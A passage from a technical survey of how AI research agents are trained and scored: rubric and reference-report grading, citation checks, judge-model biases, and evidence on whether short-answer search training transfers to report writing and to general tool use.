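| Is brief, with little context | 80% | 23% |
| Asks for practical advice or instructions | 29% | 1% |
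| Concerns a well-known topic or product | 75% | 48% |

The team looked for properties that separate the two sets, so the table leaves out what the sets share. Even so, the differences are very large.

Requests to a dedicated research service are harder to find. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,842 queries to LG AI Research's own service. The main topics included finance and business, software, science and technology, industrial hardware, education and jobs, and health. Most users weren't experts in what they asked about. Many queries had a practical purpose, and many were fragments that made sense only as part of a longer session.

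The team judged these queries unsuitable for testing expert reports, so it kept only their mix of topics. It took 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and had experts rewrite them as requests for reports. It used economics questions in place of business queries, and biology and psychology questions in place of health queries. One of the resulting tasks is about when value iteration, an algorithm for planning decisions, converges geometrically, a kind of question few of the service's users are likely to have asked.

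*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to everyday requests. The team wrote 101 requests using ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. The largest groups concern AI (16.8%), history (12.9%), business planning (11.9%), technical documentation (11.9%), consumer research (10.9%), and hypothetical or philosophical questions (10.9%). The team chose these topics for variety, so the shares don't show how often people ask about each one.

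### A built question beside a realistic request

One ResearchRubrics request is about whether social media has done society more good or more harm. The table compares it with WebExplorer's football question, which leads from a World Cup referee to the minute of a winning goal.

| | Football question | Social media request |
|---|---|---|
| Is there one answer? | Yes, the 83rd minute | No, two careful reports could reach opposite verdicts |
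| Does it define a good response? | Yes, the answer must fit every clue | Partly. It asks for good and bad effects in each area of society, with evidence, but not how to weigh them |
| Do sources conflict? | Seldom, since match records should agree | Often, so the agent must judge which studies are stronger |
| Must the agent infer or ask? | It must infer names that the builder hid | It must choose the countries, ages and period that matter, or ask |
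| When should it stop? | When a candidate passes every clue | There is no clear point, since another study might always change the verdict |
| Who reads the result? | A grader that needs only the answer | A person who may want to check the reasoning |

This request is better specified than many real ones. Sharma and colleagues illustrate their revision process with a misspelled first draft, in which an expert asked whether social media is good or bad for us and requested "some examples". A second expert reworked the draft with the first, and a third made the final adjustments, whereas ordinary users write their requests without that help.

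Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their requests. They logged three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent over two weeks and picked 203 cases in which the person reworded a request after reading the answer. In 176 of these cases, the final version added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a time period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

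These figures overstate how often requests in general are incomplete, because the team selected people who felt they needed to try again. Some of the added details may also have come from the agent's first answer rather than from what the person originally had in mind.

The team then removed such details from benchmark requests, for example by changing "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers", and scored the responses against the original requests. The responses met fewer of the criteria, although their citations supported their claims about as well as before. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did notice, they often made an assumption instead of asking.

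Guessing is the right approach to an obfuscated question, because if the agent guesses the wrong novel, one of the clues will eventually rule it out. But if it guesses a user's budget or purpose wrongly, more searching won't correct the mistake, because that information isn't on any web page.

Builders can also create incomplete requests by starting from detailed ones. *IntentRL* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a model cut a detailed request down to its main topic and list what it removed, phrased as wishes in the user's own voice. The builder then knows what the imagined user wanted, much as the builder of a search question knows the answer.

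### Whether search is enough

The Chinese company StepFun argues in its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) that search and research are different tasks. In its account, search deals with well-specified questions that have fixed answers, while research also involves working out what the user wants, planning, checking sources against each other and writing a structured report. StepFun criticizes developers for optimizing for multi-hop questions, which it says produces agents that resemble efficient web crawlers, collecting scattered facts without turning them into a coherent argument.

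The comparison above supports the first part of this argument, that questions with fixed answers omit much of what users need. The second part is that optimizing for these questions makes agents worse at research. StepFun presents this only as a diagnosis, and confirming it would require a controlled experiment.

StepFun also still uses built questions. It extracts pieces containing 10 to 40 entities from public databases of facts, checks each fact with a new search, and has a model write an obfuscated multi-hop question. These questions train one of four skills; the other three are planning, checking and report writing.

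Tasks with known answers are worth keeping because an agent that gets small facts wrong will give bad advice, however well it writes. A report on social media depends on many such facts, including what a study measured, whom it covered and whether a later study agreed. A recommendation about monitors depends on prices and specifications.

The Search Arena data also contain more fact-finding than the 19.3% figure suggests. In a sample of 100 requests, 43% called for a single verifiable answer, because requests for instructions or explanations can have a right answer too. Requests that need several clues combined make up 36%, which is far below BrowseComp's 92% but still a substantial share.

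Agents' own searches are mostly for facts. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, examined 14.44 million searches that agents had sent to a search service for researchers. They grouped related searches into sessions and had a model label about 112,600 of the sessions. The model labelled 88.6% as fact-seeking, 7.4% as needing reasoning and 4.0% as looking for a method.

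This is consistent with agents breaking open-ended requests into factual ones, but it can't confirm that they do, because the logs don't include the original requests and some of the searches may come from agents working on artificial questions. Ning and colleagues found that fewer than 0.4% of sampled searches resembled questions from four well-known benchmarks, but those benchmarks didn't include BrowseComp.

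Agents also seem to have trouble stopping even when they are looking for a fact. In the logs, fact-seeking sessions had the most repeated searches, and the repetition increased as a session went on.

### Scoring without an answer key

The usual way to score an open-ended response is with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, write the score as

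$$S(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the response, $r_k$ a criterion written for that request and $w_k$ its weight. $J$ is a judge model's verdict: 1 if the response satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. A negative weight marks a fault, so "satisfying" that criterion costs points.

Three of the criteria for the social media request are:

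- The response covers at least five areas of society (+5).
- It mentions a law or policy response (+3).
- It makes sweeping claims, especially about mental health, without citations (−4).

Suppose a report covers five areas, mentions no laws and partly commits the fault by making a few unsupported claims. It scores $(5 + 0 - 2)/8$, or 0.375. Sharma and colleagues also tried a version with only two verdicts, which is more lenient towards faults because "partly" counts as "not satisfied". The penalty then disappears and the same report scores $5/8$, or 0.625.

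Good rubrics take a long time to write. People wrote all 2,593 criteria in ResearchRubrics, between 20 and 43 for each request. The whole benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per request.

Several other benchmarks use rubrics or similar checklists:

- HealthBench covers health questions and deducts points for harmful content, so a score can fall below zero.
- ResearchQA asks research questions and has a separate rubric for each.
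- ScholarQA asks for syntheses of scientific literature and also scores the citations.
- LiveResearchBench has 100 tasks that require current information from the web, and a judge model scores coverage, presentation and citations.
- Mind2Web 2 asks agents to collect cited information that meets explicit conditions, and scores it with a tree of yes-or-no checks.

Sharma and colleagues object that models wrote LiveResearchBench's criteria and people only reviewed them, which may have anchored the reviewers to the models' ideas. They also argue that Mind2Web 2 includes only tasks an automatic judge can handle. The people who wrote their own benchmark's criteria had strong technical backgrounds but were not specialists in each topic.

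DEER applies the same 101 criteria to every report and adds expert notes on what each task requires. The fixed list makes an agent's weaknesses easier to compare across tasks, and the notes cover what a general list would miss.

### Comparing with a reference report

DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level tasks in 22 fields, compares each report with a reference report. A judge model scores both on how well they follow instructions, how comprehensive and readable they are, and how much insight they offer. Xie and colleagues use the same four headings for QUEST's open-ended training tasks and calculate

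$$\text{score} = \frac{J(r_{\text{cand}})}{J(r_{\text{cand}}) + J(r_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $J(r_{\text{cand}})$ is the weighted score of the agent's report and $J(r_{\text{ref}})$ that of the reference, both between 0 and 1.

DeepResearch Bench uses a ratio of this kind, so a report that is as good as the reference scores 0.5. If the reference gets 0.8, an agent's report that gets 0.6 scores 0.43, and even a perfect one scores only 0.56. Sharma and colleagues cite leading agents' scores of below 50% as further evidence that the agents are weak. But a score of 48% on this benchmark means that a report was nearly as good as the reference, whereas 48% on an ordinary rubric means that it earned less than half of the available points.

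Language models generated both the reference reports and the detailed criteria for DeepResearch Bench, so a report may score well partly because it fits a model's standard for a good report.

### Checking the citations

A judge model can open each cited page and check whether it supports the claim. Wen and colleagues compute the fraction of cited documents that support the claims citing them. Xie and colleagues compute a similar fraction but leave out citations where the judge can't tell whether the page supports the claim.

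Both ratios ignore claims without citations, so a report with one well-supported citation and 40 uncited claims would score 100%. Han and colleagues therefore also extract the uncited claims and look for a source for each one earlier in the report. In one of their examples, a sentence cites a source for solar cells with an efficiency above 45%, and the next sentence explains the improvement without a citation. The checker tests the second sentence against the first one's source. A later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane has no source anywhere in the report.

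Even a thorough check shows only that a source agrees with the report. The source may be wrong, or the report may answer a different question from the one the user meant. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the agents' citations remained accurate while their responses became less useful.

### How the scores can mislead

A judge may be too generous. Xie and colleagues first had a judge score each report by itself, using the same three verdicts as in the rubric formula. About half of the reports got nearly full marks, which made it hard to tell good reports from poor ones. They suspect the judge was lenient because it had nothing to compare each report with.

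They then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model and declare a win, a tie or a loss. The agent lost almost every time, so this was no more informative. The ratio above, their third attempt, works better because a report can lose to the reference and still get credit for coming close.

However, scoring reports individually doesn't always inflate marks. The commercial agents in ResearchRubrics averaged less than 68%, even though their reports were scored without a reference for comparison. Its criteria are specific and written by people, and some carry penalties, which probably makes full marks much harder to get.

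Judges also disagree with human experts. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, which is 1 when the judge and the experts always give the same verdict. It was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible verdicts, but 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a third option creates more ways to disagree. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement slightly, but having a model add detail to them lowered it by about 20 points.

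More detailed criteria don't necessarily help either. Han and colleagues compared judges with experts on 45 reports. The correlation was 0.66 when the judges had only broad headings and 0.64 when they also had the detailed criteria. It rose to 0.73 once they had the expert's notes on the task. The correlation between experts was 0.81. The judges seem to have needed knowledge of the subject more than instructions about what to look for.

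Length can raise a score without making a report more useful. Most positive criteria check whether something is present, so an extra paragraph may earn points and will rarely lose any unless the rubric penalizes padding. Users in Search Arena also tended to prefer longer responses, though the effect was less than half as strong for factual lookups. Longer responses may also have been more complete, and the data can't separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness.

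Users also favoured responses with more citations, whether or not the citations were relevant. Citations unrelated to the claim were associated with winning votes almost as strongly (0.27) as citations that supported it (0.29). A judge designed to agree with users' votes could learn the same preference.

When a benchmark averages all its scores into one number, a high score for format can hide a weak response. In DEER, research agents scored above 7 out of 10 for format and style but below 5 for fulfilling the request.

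All these methods also rely on someone other than the user to decide what a good response is. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts compare pairs of responses from 100 Search Arena conversations. Excluding ties, the experts preferred the same response as the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

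## Whether the skill carries over to reports and other tool use

Most of the gains described so far were measured on tests that resemble the training questions, each a puzzle with one short answer. Transfer means improvement on a kind of task the agent never practised, such as writing a report. Measuring it requires two scores on the new task, one for the trained agent and one for the same model before training, but published comparisons often include only the first.

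### Asking short-answer agents for reports

Shao and colleagues ran several open search agents on HealthBench, ResearchQA, ScholarQA and DeepResearch Bench, four tests that call for long responses. They gave each agent the test's official prompt and required a full report. Developers had trained most of these agents mainly on short-answer questions and hadn't tested them on requests like these. The team also ran its own agent, DR Tulu, which it had trained on open-ended requests, and Qwen3-8B, the Alibaba model that DR Tulu started from.

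| Agent | Search training | Average score | Without citation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-7B | Short answers | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| Search-R1-7B | Short answers | 14.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with the team's search tools | None | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | None | 36.5 | 46.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Short answers | 44.4 | 55.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B, from Alibaba | Short answers | 50.0 | 61.6 |
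| DR Tulu-8B | Short answers and reports | 65.6 | 67.4 |

The last column gives each agent's average recalculated without ScholarQA's two citation scores. ScholarQA averages four scores: how much of the rubric the response covers, how relevant it is, how well its citations support its claims, and how many of its claims have a supporting citation. The short-answer agents gave no citations, so they got zero for the last two and couldn't score above 50 on that test.

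This shrinks DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch from 15.6 points to 5.8. On ScholarQA, Tongyi's responses covered 89.5% of the rubric and DR Tulu's 92.4%. The penalty is fair because readers need citations to check a report, but failing to cite the right material is a different problem from failing to find it.

Search-R1 and ASearcher, which were trained on short answers, did much worse than the untrained Qwen3-8B, even when citation scores are left out. But both started from Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, and the comparison doesn't include that model's score before training. It therefore doesn't show whether the training lowered their scores, or by how much.

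The responses from Search-R1 and ASearcher suggest that both had learned to be brief. Search-R1's responses covered only 9.7% of the ScholarQA rubric but scored 79.0% for relevance, while ASearcher's covered 13.7% and scored 94.0%. Search-R1's exact-match reward explains its brevity well.

Another agent, WebThinker-32B, averaged 28.9 on the four tests in its default mode and 50.2 in its report mode, where a program guides the model through writing a report. Its ScholarQA responses were about 48 times as long in report mode. Both modes use the same model, so a low score on these tests can come from how an agent presents its findings as well as from poor research.

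### What WebExplorer's lead can show

WebExplorer is a better test of transfer because its base model, Qwen3-8B, is also in the table. WebExplorer scored 12.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B with search tools and 7.9 points higher than Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval.

The smaller gain, measured against simple retrieval, is probably the fairer one. Simple retrieval runs a single search with the user's request and gives the model the top ten snippets. In the other setup, the model decides what to search for and when to stop. The untrained model covered 69.2% of the ScholarQA rubric with simple retrieval but only 42.8% when it ran the searches itself. An agent would recover much of that difference just by learning to use its tools competently.

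Even the smaller gain may come partly from imitating a stronger model rather than from practice on short answers. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on about 13,000 examples from a commercial model's correct trajectories, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 12,000 questions. The trajectories include the commercial model's planning and reading as well as its answers, so imitating them could improve reports whatever the original questions were. The published long-form scores cover only the finished agent, so they don't show how much each stage contributed.

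The reward in the second stage also left the agent free to explain itself:

$$R = 0.2 \cdot R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ checks that tool calls and thoughts follow the required layout, and a judge model determines $R_{\text{correct}}$, so extra explanation doesn't lower the reward. This may partly explain why WebExplorer still wrote usable reports and Search-R1 didn't, although their base models also differed.

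Liu and colleagues point to another kind of transfer, to new subjects. Their training questions concern the sort of facts found in Wikipedia, but WebExplorer scored 17.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is largely about science and mathematics, and beat several agents four times its size. Reinforcement learning contributed little to that result, raising the exam score only from 16.0% to 17.3%, though it nearly doubled the BrowseComp score, from 7.9% to 15.7%. The exam also has short answers, so it doesn't test transfer to a new kind of response.

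Shao and colleagues ran a more direct experiment while building DR Tulu. They used GPT-5 to generate 16,000 trajectories, some for short-answer questions and some for open-ended requests, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the full mixture and on each kind alone. Removing the open-ended trajectories substantially lowered scores on all the long-form tests. When the short-answer ones were removed instead, long-form scores hardly changed, but the model did noticeably worse on 2Wiki, a set of multi-hop questions. They concluded that short-answer training alone doesn't reliably transfer to open-ended research.

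This is good evidence because the base model and the teacher stayed the same. Removing one kind of trajectory also made the training set smaller, but that probably doesn't explain the result. Training on 5% of the full mixture (about 800 trajectories) already gave large gains on the long-form tests, and the gains mostly levelled off beyond half the mixture.

The experiment provides less evidence about harder training questions, because its short-answer set drew on HotpotQA and similar collections, which require far less searching than the tasks FORT or WebSailor builds. An agent that has to weigh dozens of candidates and conflicting clues may learn something useful for reports that a two-step question can't teach, but Shao and colleagues didn't test this.

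### Two agents with the same base model

Xie and colleagues compared Tongyi DeepResearch with a 30-billion-parameter version of QUEST. Both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Tongyi's artificial training questions each had a single answer, while QUEST's training also included requests for reports and tasks with several conditions to satisfy.

| Test | What the agent must produce | Tongyi | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
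| BrowseComp | One hidden fact | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A short academic answer | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | A short answer to an assistant's task | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | One hidden fact from a fixed collection | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| WideSearch | A large set of facts | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Cited information that meets explicit conditions | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
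| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Tongyi did better on three of the four short-answer tests, and QUEST did better on every test that called for more than a single answer. Tongyi had the higher BrowseComp score but QUEST wrote the better reports, which suggests that finding hidden facts is not the main skill behind a good report. The results in this table fit Xie and colleagues' conclusion that an agent's abilities follow the tasks in its training data.

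This doesn't establish that the tasks alone made the difference. Tongyi was the teacher model that produced QUEST's trajectories. For the open-ended requests, GPT-5.2 then polished the final reports, and GPT-5-mini added citations to the responses. QUEST could therefore imitate a stronger model's writing, while Tongyi's own training may not have included such examples. That would help explain why QUEST wrote better reports than Tongyi but was still worse at finding hidden facts.

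The size of the LiveResearchBench gap also calls for some caution. A 35-billion-parameter QUEST with a newer base model did better than the 30-billion version on the other seven tests but scored 68.2 on this one, 5.9 points lower. Something other than general research ability clearly affects the score. Still, the 17.8-point gap between QUEST-30B and Tongyi is hard to dismiss.

A separate experiment tracked the scores of the larger QUEST model through training, starting from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Fine-tuning alone raised most scores on tests with checkable answers but lowered report scores. Adding an earlier stage, in which the model practised summarizing its own search history and extracting information from web pages, improved the overall results. Reinforcement learning then raised report scores substantially but slightly lowered scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam.

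The fine-tuning mixture already included requests for reports, so the fall after fine-tuning isn't clear evidence that practice on facts harms report writing. These requests made up 1,958 of the 7,028 tasks and about 19% of the trajectories, a modest share that didn't prevent the fall. The remaining 81% of trajectories, which taught other kinds of response, may have caused it. Another possible cause is the teacher, Tongyi, which is built on an older model than the one learning from it. The newer model may already have been better at planning a report. Xie and colleagues didn't vary the mixture or the teacher, so their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

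They also fine-tuned much smaller models on the same data. One with two billion parameters was competitive with o3 and OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam but fell far behind on both report tests. This is probably the clearest sign in their results that a model can learn to find facts well without learning to write good reports. The small model had seen the same mixture of tasks as the larger ones, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its weakness. Organizing a large amount of material into a coherent argument may need a larger model.

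### A short-answer agent that writes good reports

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from an agent whose training data contained no open-ended requests. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Tongyi DeepResearch on trajectories for questions from OpenSeeker and REDSearcher. They kept a main agent's trajectory only if its final answer was correct.

SearchSwarm learns to delegate. A main agent splits the question into parts and writes a brief for each, and fresh copies of the same model do the searching. The main agent sees only the report each copy sends back. In one example, the question gave seven clues to an Australian motorway. The main agent sent out three copies, and all three suggested the Coomera Connector in Queensland. It then found that the clue about the construction consortium didn't quite fit, and sent two more copies to check before it answered.

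The fine-tuned agent did better than Tongyi on all four of the tests that Shao and colleagues had used:

| Test | Tongyi | SearchSwarm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 46.5 | 79.2 | 32.7 |
| ResearchQA | 66.7 | 80.2 | 13.5 |
| HealthBench | 46.2 | 52.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.6 | 44.4 | 3.8 |
| Average | 50.0 | 64.2 | 14.2 |

That average is 1.4 points below DR Tulu's, although DR Tulu is a smaller model. If practice on short-answer questions can bring a model this close, builders might not need open-ended training tasks.

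Much of the gain comes from citations, however. Tongyi's ScholarQA responses scored 89.5 for coverage and 96.4 for relevance, which together contributed 46.5 points to its score. Perfect content without citations would have scored 50. Better content can therefore account for at most 3.5 points of the gain on that test, and citations must account for the rest:

$$32.7 - \left(50 - \frac{89.5 + 96.4}{4}\right) \approx 29.2$$

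Averaged over the four tests, those 29.2 points account for 7.3 points of the 14.2-point rise in the average score, so at least half of the apparent transfer comes from the agent learning to show its sources.

Lan and colleagues ran only 200 questions each from ResearchQA and HealthBench, while Tongyi's scores come from larger samples. The 13.5-point gain on ResearchQA is probably too large for the choice of questions to explain. The 6.6-point gain on HealthBench is less certain. When Shao and colleagues ran one model twice on HealthBench, its score differed by an average of 17.1 points, apparently per question. Over 200 questions, that variation would typically move the mean by about 1.5 points, but a sample with easier questions could move it further.

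### Short questions with long responses

Why did the citations appear, when the training questions had short answers? Lan and colleagues suggest that the answer lies in how they collected the trajectories. Their instructions told the main agent to write a complete explanation before giving its answer. It had to

- assume that the reader knew nothing about the subject
- identify every person, place or thing that the question described indirectly
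- show how each one met every condition, with a citation for each judgement
- compare any rival candidates and explain why it had rejected them
- admit which points it couldn't confirm.

The team checked the bare answer that followed against the answer key. The copies that searched also wrote self-contained reports with citations for every important conclusion. So the model practised writing cited reports throughout its training, even though each question asked for a single name or number.

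This explanation fits the ScholarQA result very well. Tongyi gave no citations on that test, SearchSwarm's training constantly required them, and the citation part of the score rose sharply. It would also explain why other short-answer agents did worse. An agent that learns to stop after naming *The Salt Ledger* gets no practice at explaining to a reader how the novel fits the clues.

Lan and colleagues also offer a second explanation: delegation teaches an agent to divide a broad subject into parts and explore several possibilities at once, which a report needs as well. The ResearchQA gain could come from either. There are two further possibilities that they don't separate from these:

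1. For some trajectories, a stronger model than the one doing the delegated searches acted as the main agent. Imitating it may have improved the student's writing and judgement directly.
2. SearchSwarm can send out many copies of itself during the test, so it may simply read more than Tongyi before it writes.

The second possibility is serious. With delegation turned off, SearchSwarm scored 52.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5% for Tongyi in the same setup. With delegation, it scored 68.1% on the full test. Training evidently improved the agent even when it worked alone, but a large part of its advantage on BrowseComp depended on delegating searches to copies of itself. The four long-form tests did not include a run without delegation.

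Giving Tongyi the same instructions doesn't provide the missing comparison either. The untrained model never used the delegation tool, so Lan and colleagues reused its official short-answer scores and took its long-form scores from earlier tests. They don't report whether the new instructions alone would have made it cite its sources.

A better test would keep the questions, the teacher and the tools the same and train two models, one on the full trajectories and the other on trajectories with the same searches but only the bare answer at the end. If the first model wrote much better reports than the second, the long responses would explain the improvement. If both improved about equally, the cause would be the searching or the delegation. This experiment would take little extra work for anyone who has the trajectories, since it needs no new questions.

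SearchSwarm's instructions also tell the agent that each question has a unique answer satisfying every condition, and that it shouldn't excuse a failure by calling the question ambiguous. This is sensible for a built puzzle, but requests for reports almost never have a unique answer, and real requests are often ambiguous. The four long-form tests credit SearchSwarm for thorough, cited responses but provide little evidence of whether it would notice that it had misunderstood the person.

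### From reports back to facts

Transfer can also run the other way. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only open-ended requests, but its score on short-answer questions rose too:

| Test | Qwen3-8B with search tools | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 70.5 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| 2Wiki | 44.0 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| WebWalkerQA | 27.9 | 31.9 | 39.0 |
| Average | 47.5 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

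The fine-tuning mixture included short-answer questions, so the first and larger gain isn't transfer. The second gain is 3.3 points, mostly from WebWalkerQA, where the agent must navigate a website's pages to find information. Shao and colleagues used 1,000 questions for each of the other two tests, so the 0.4-point gain on SimpleQA is well within the margin of error, and the 2.4-point gain on 2Wiki could be partly chance.

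It makes sense that practice on reports would help here, since reports depend on many small facts. At the least, the agent could still give short answers after training on reports.

Some systems designed for reports do fail at this. Shao and colleagues give the example of Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed program that uses a language model to write literature reviews. It was asked to name, in fewer than ten words, the two scientists who first isolated a certain soil bacterium. It named them in a full sentence, then added another about an earlier researcher who had discovered a different species. The system gave the requested fact but still wrote in the style of a review, which is the opposite of Search-R1's problem.

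DR Tulu did much worse on a harder kind of search. When Xie and colleagues ran it on Mind2Web 2, it succeeded on only 1.6% of the tasks, about two of the 120, far below Tongyi and QUEST-30B. They concluded that DR Tulu is good at reports but poor at tasks with checkable requirements, and they didn't test it on the other benchmarks of that kind.

DR Tulu has only eight billion parameters, so its size may explain part of the difference from the larger agents. Another likely cause is that it searches less. The developers allow it at most ten tool calls per request, and on ScholarQA it averaged 4.3, compared with 23 for Tongyi. A report can earn most of its points from a few good sources, but on Mind2Web 2 an agent that stops after a handful of searches will often leave one of the conditions unmet.

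A small medical test suggests a similar division. Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts on 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants, such as how a particular variant causes disease. The agent had to write a report that supported its conclusion. DR Tulu was competitive with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the quality of its evidence and on connecting sources, but both more often reached the conclusion experts had recorded. Training on reports taught the small agent to present evidence well but did not make it equally good at working out the answer.

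Difficult short-answer questions are worth keeping in training because they make an agent keep looking for obscure facts. Rubrics reward an agent for covering a subject, so a report that misses one such fact may lose very little credit. A question built around that fact gives no credit until the agent finds it.

### Tools other than search

Search agents use the same few tools for every question, but developers also want agents that can book travel, change a customer's order or work with unfamiliar software. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes 4,417 general tasks intended to teach agents to use a wider range of tools. An agent automatically builds these tasks and 1,827 small artificial environments for them.

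The process starts with a category, such as planning a trip. The building agent collects information from the web and stores it in a database, then writes tools for using it, such as one that lists all the hotels in a city. Next it proposes a simple task and writes two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks whether a solution is valid. The solving program may use only the tools, not the database directly, which ensures that another agent could solve the task in the same way. If the checker rejects the solution, the building agent corrects one of the programs. It then makes the task harder, adding new tools if necessary.

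One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou. No city, hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and the second day's budget depends on the hotel. If the hotel costs at least 800 yuan, the two restaurant meals together must cost less than 350, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels.

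Grading takes about as little work as it does with an answer key, but several different trips could pass the checker. The task is still narrower than most requests for travel advice, because the person has turned every preference into a rule, so the agent doesn't have to judge which trip would be more enjoyable.

The tasks were hard for the models of the time. On a sample of 50, the DeepSeek model that had built them solved 12% on its first try, and the best commercial model solved 62%.

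To see whether the skill carried over, the DeepSeek team trained a fine-tuned version of its model with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone, then tested it on three benchmarks whose environments hadn't appeared in training. In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test how well it uses software through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Scores rose substantially on all three. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier model whose reinforcement learning for agents used only search and coding environments, did no better on these benchmarks than the fine-tuned version had before its reinforcement learning.

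Even a large amount of practice at searching and coding didn't appear to help with other tools, but the two models compared weren't matched. V3.2-Exp is a separate model that the company had already trained, and the team didn't give the fine-tuned version the same amount of practice on search and code. The evidence would be stronger if both models had started from the same point and trained for equally long.

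Variety is a more likely cause of the difference than automatic grading, which can't explain it because the search and coding tasks were graded automatically too. With 1,827 environments, the agent keeps meeting tools it has never used and has to learn what they do from their descriptions. A search agent can succeed without reading those descriptions carefully, because its tools never change.

Xie and colleagues found this kind of problem in QUEST. Fine-tuning lowered its score on BrowseComp-Plus, even though the agent had practised finding hidden facts, which that test asks for. The test allowed only one search tool, and the fine-tuned agent kept trying to use others it had learned to use. A skill that depends on a particular set of tools can fail on a very similar task when one of them is missing.

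Another possible explanation for DeepSeek's result is that the general tasks resembled the tests, even though the tools were different. Planning a trip with a hotel database is much more like airline customer service than searching for an obscure novel is. To separate the effects of variety and similarity, a developer could train one agent on thousands of trip-planning tasks in a few environments and another on the same number of tasks spread over many kinds of work.

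Some habits may carry over when they shouldn't. The DeepSeek team noticed that in tests of tool use, its finished model often checked its work repeatedly until it ran out of context. This is useful when a question has five vague clues and many answers that almost fit, but wasteful when the agent only has to change a file. The team doesn't trace the habit to the search tasks, so this is only a possible case of harmful transfer.

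More encouragingly, the developers of GLM-4.5 reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning focused on web search and software engineering also improved general tool use. This may not contradict DeepSeek's finding, since the starting models and tests were different. Long searches may teach persistence to a model that can already handle unfamiliar tools but gives up too early, while more practice with the same search engine is unlikely to help a model that misreads the tools' descriptions.

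### The results side by side

The table lists the direction of each effect and the main reason for caution. "Reports" means the long-form tests, including those that ask for a long answer rather than a formal report.

| Study | Training tasks | Test | Effect | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tested by Shao and colleagues | Short-answer questions | Reports | Better than the base model | Also imitated a commercial model |
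| Shao and colleagues, fine-tuning | Short-answer questions only | Reports | Much worse than with open-ended requests included | Fairly easy questions |
| Xie and colleagues, fine-tuning | Mostly checkable tasks, some reports | Reports | Worse than the base model | Older model as teacher |
| Lan and colleagues | Short-answer questions with long, cited responses | Reports | Much better than the base model | At least half of the gain is citations |
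| Shao and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Open-ended requests only | Short answers | Slightly better | Most of the gain is on one test |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general tasks | Varied artificial environments | Other tools | Better | Tasks may resemble the tests |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, earlier model | Search and coding | Other tools | No improvement | Not a matched comparison |
| GLM-4.5 | Search and software engineering | Other tools | Better | Different model and tests from DeepSeek's |

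## Adding tasks without a single answer to the training mix

The most direct way to make an agent better at writing reports is to train it on requests for reports, but reports are hard to grade. Comparing a response with an answer key takes almost no work. Without a key, the builder needs another way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

### Two kinds of task in one run

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the company trained its agent on both browsing tasks with stored answers and open-ended tasks with rubrics. A model that reasons before grading scored both kinds of task.

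*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the team drew the open-ended part of its training mix from older data for training helpful models, keeping requests where a search tool measurably improved the response. The team then wrote rubrics for these requests and used a reward model for scoring. The filter is sensible because requests that don't benefit from search teach an agent little about searching.

Two kinds of reward in one run can have very different scales. Suppose an agent answers a factual question eight times, getting a reward of 1 for each of four right answers and 0 for each of four wrong ones. It also writes eight reports, and the judge gives four of them 0.71 and the other four 0.69. If training subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, the better attempts get an advantage of +1 in both groups. A gap of 0.02, which may be only noise in the judge's scores,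 then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. DeepSeek only subtracts the mean, so the advantages are ±0.5 for the answers and ±0.01 for the reports. This reduces the effect of noise, but also the effect of real differences between reports.

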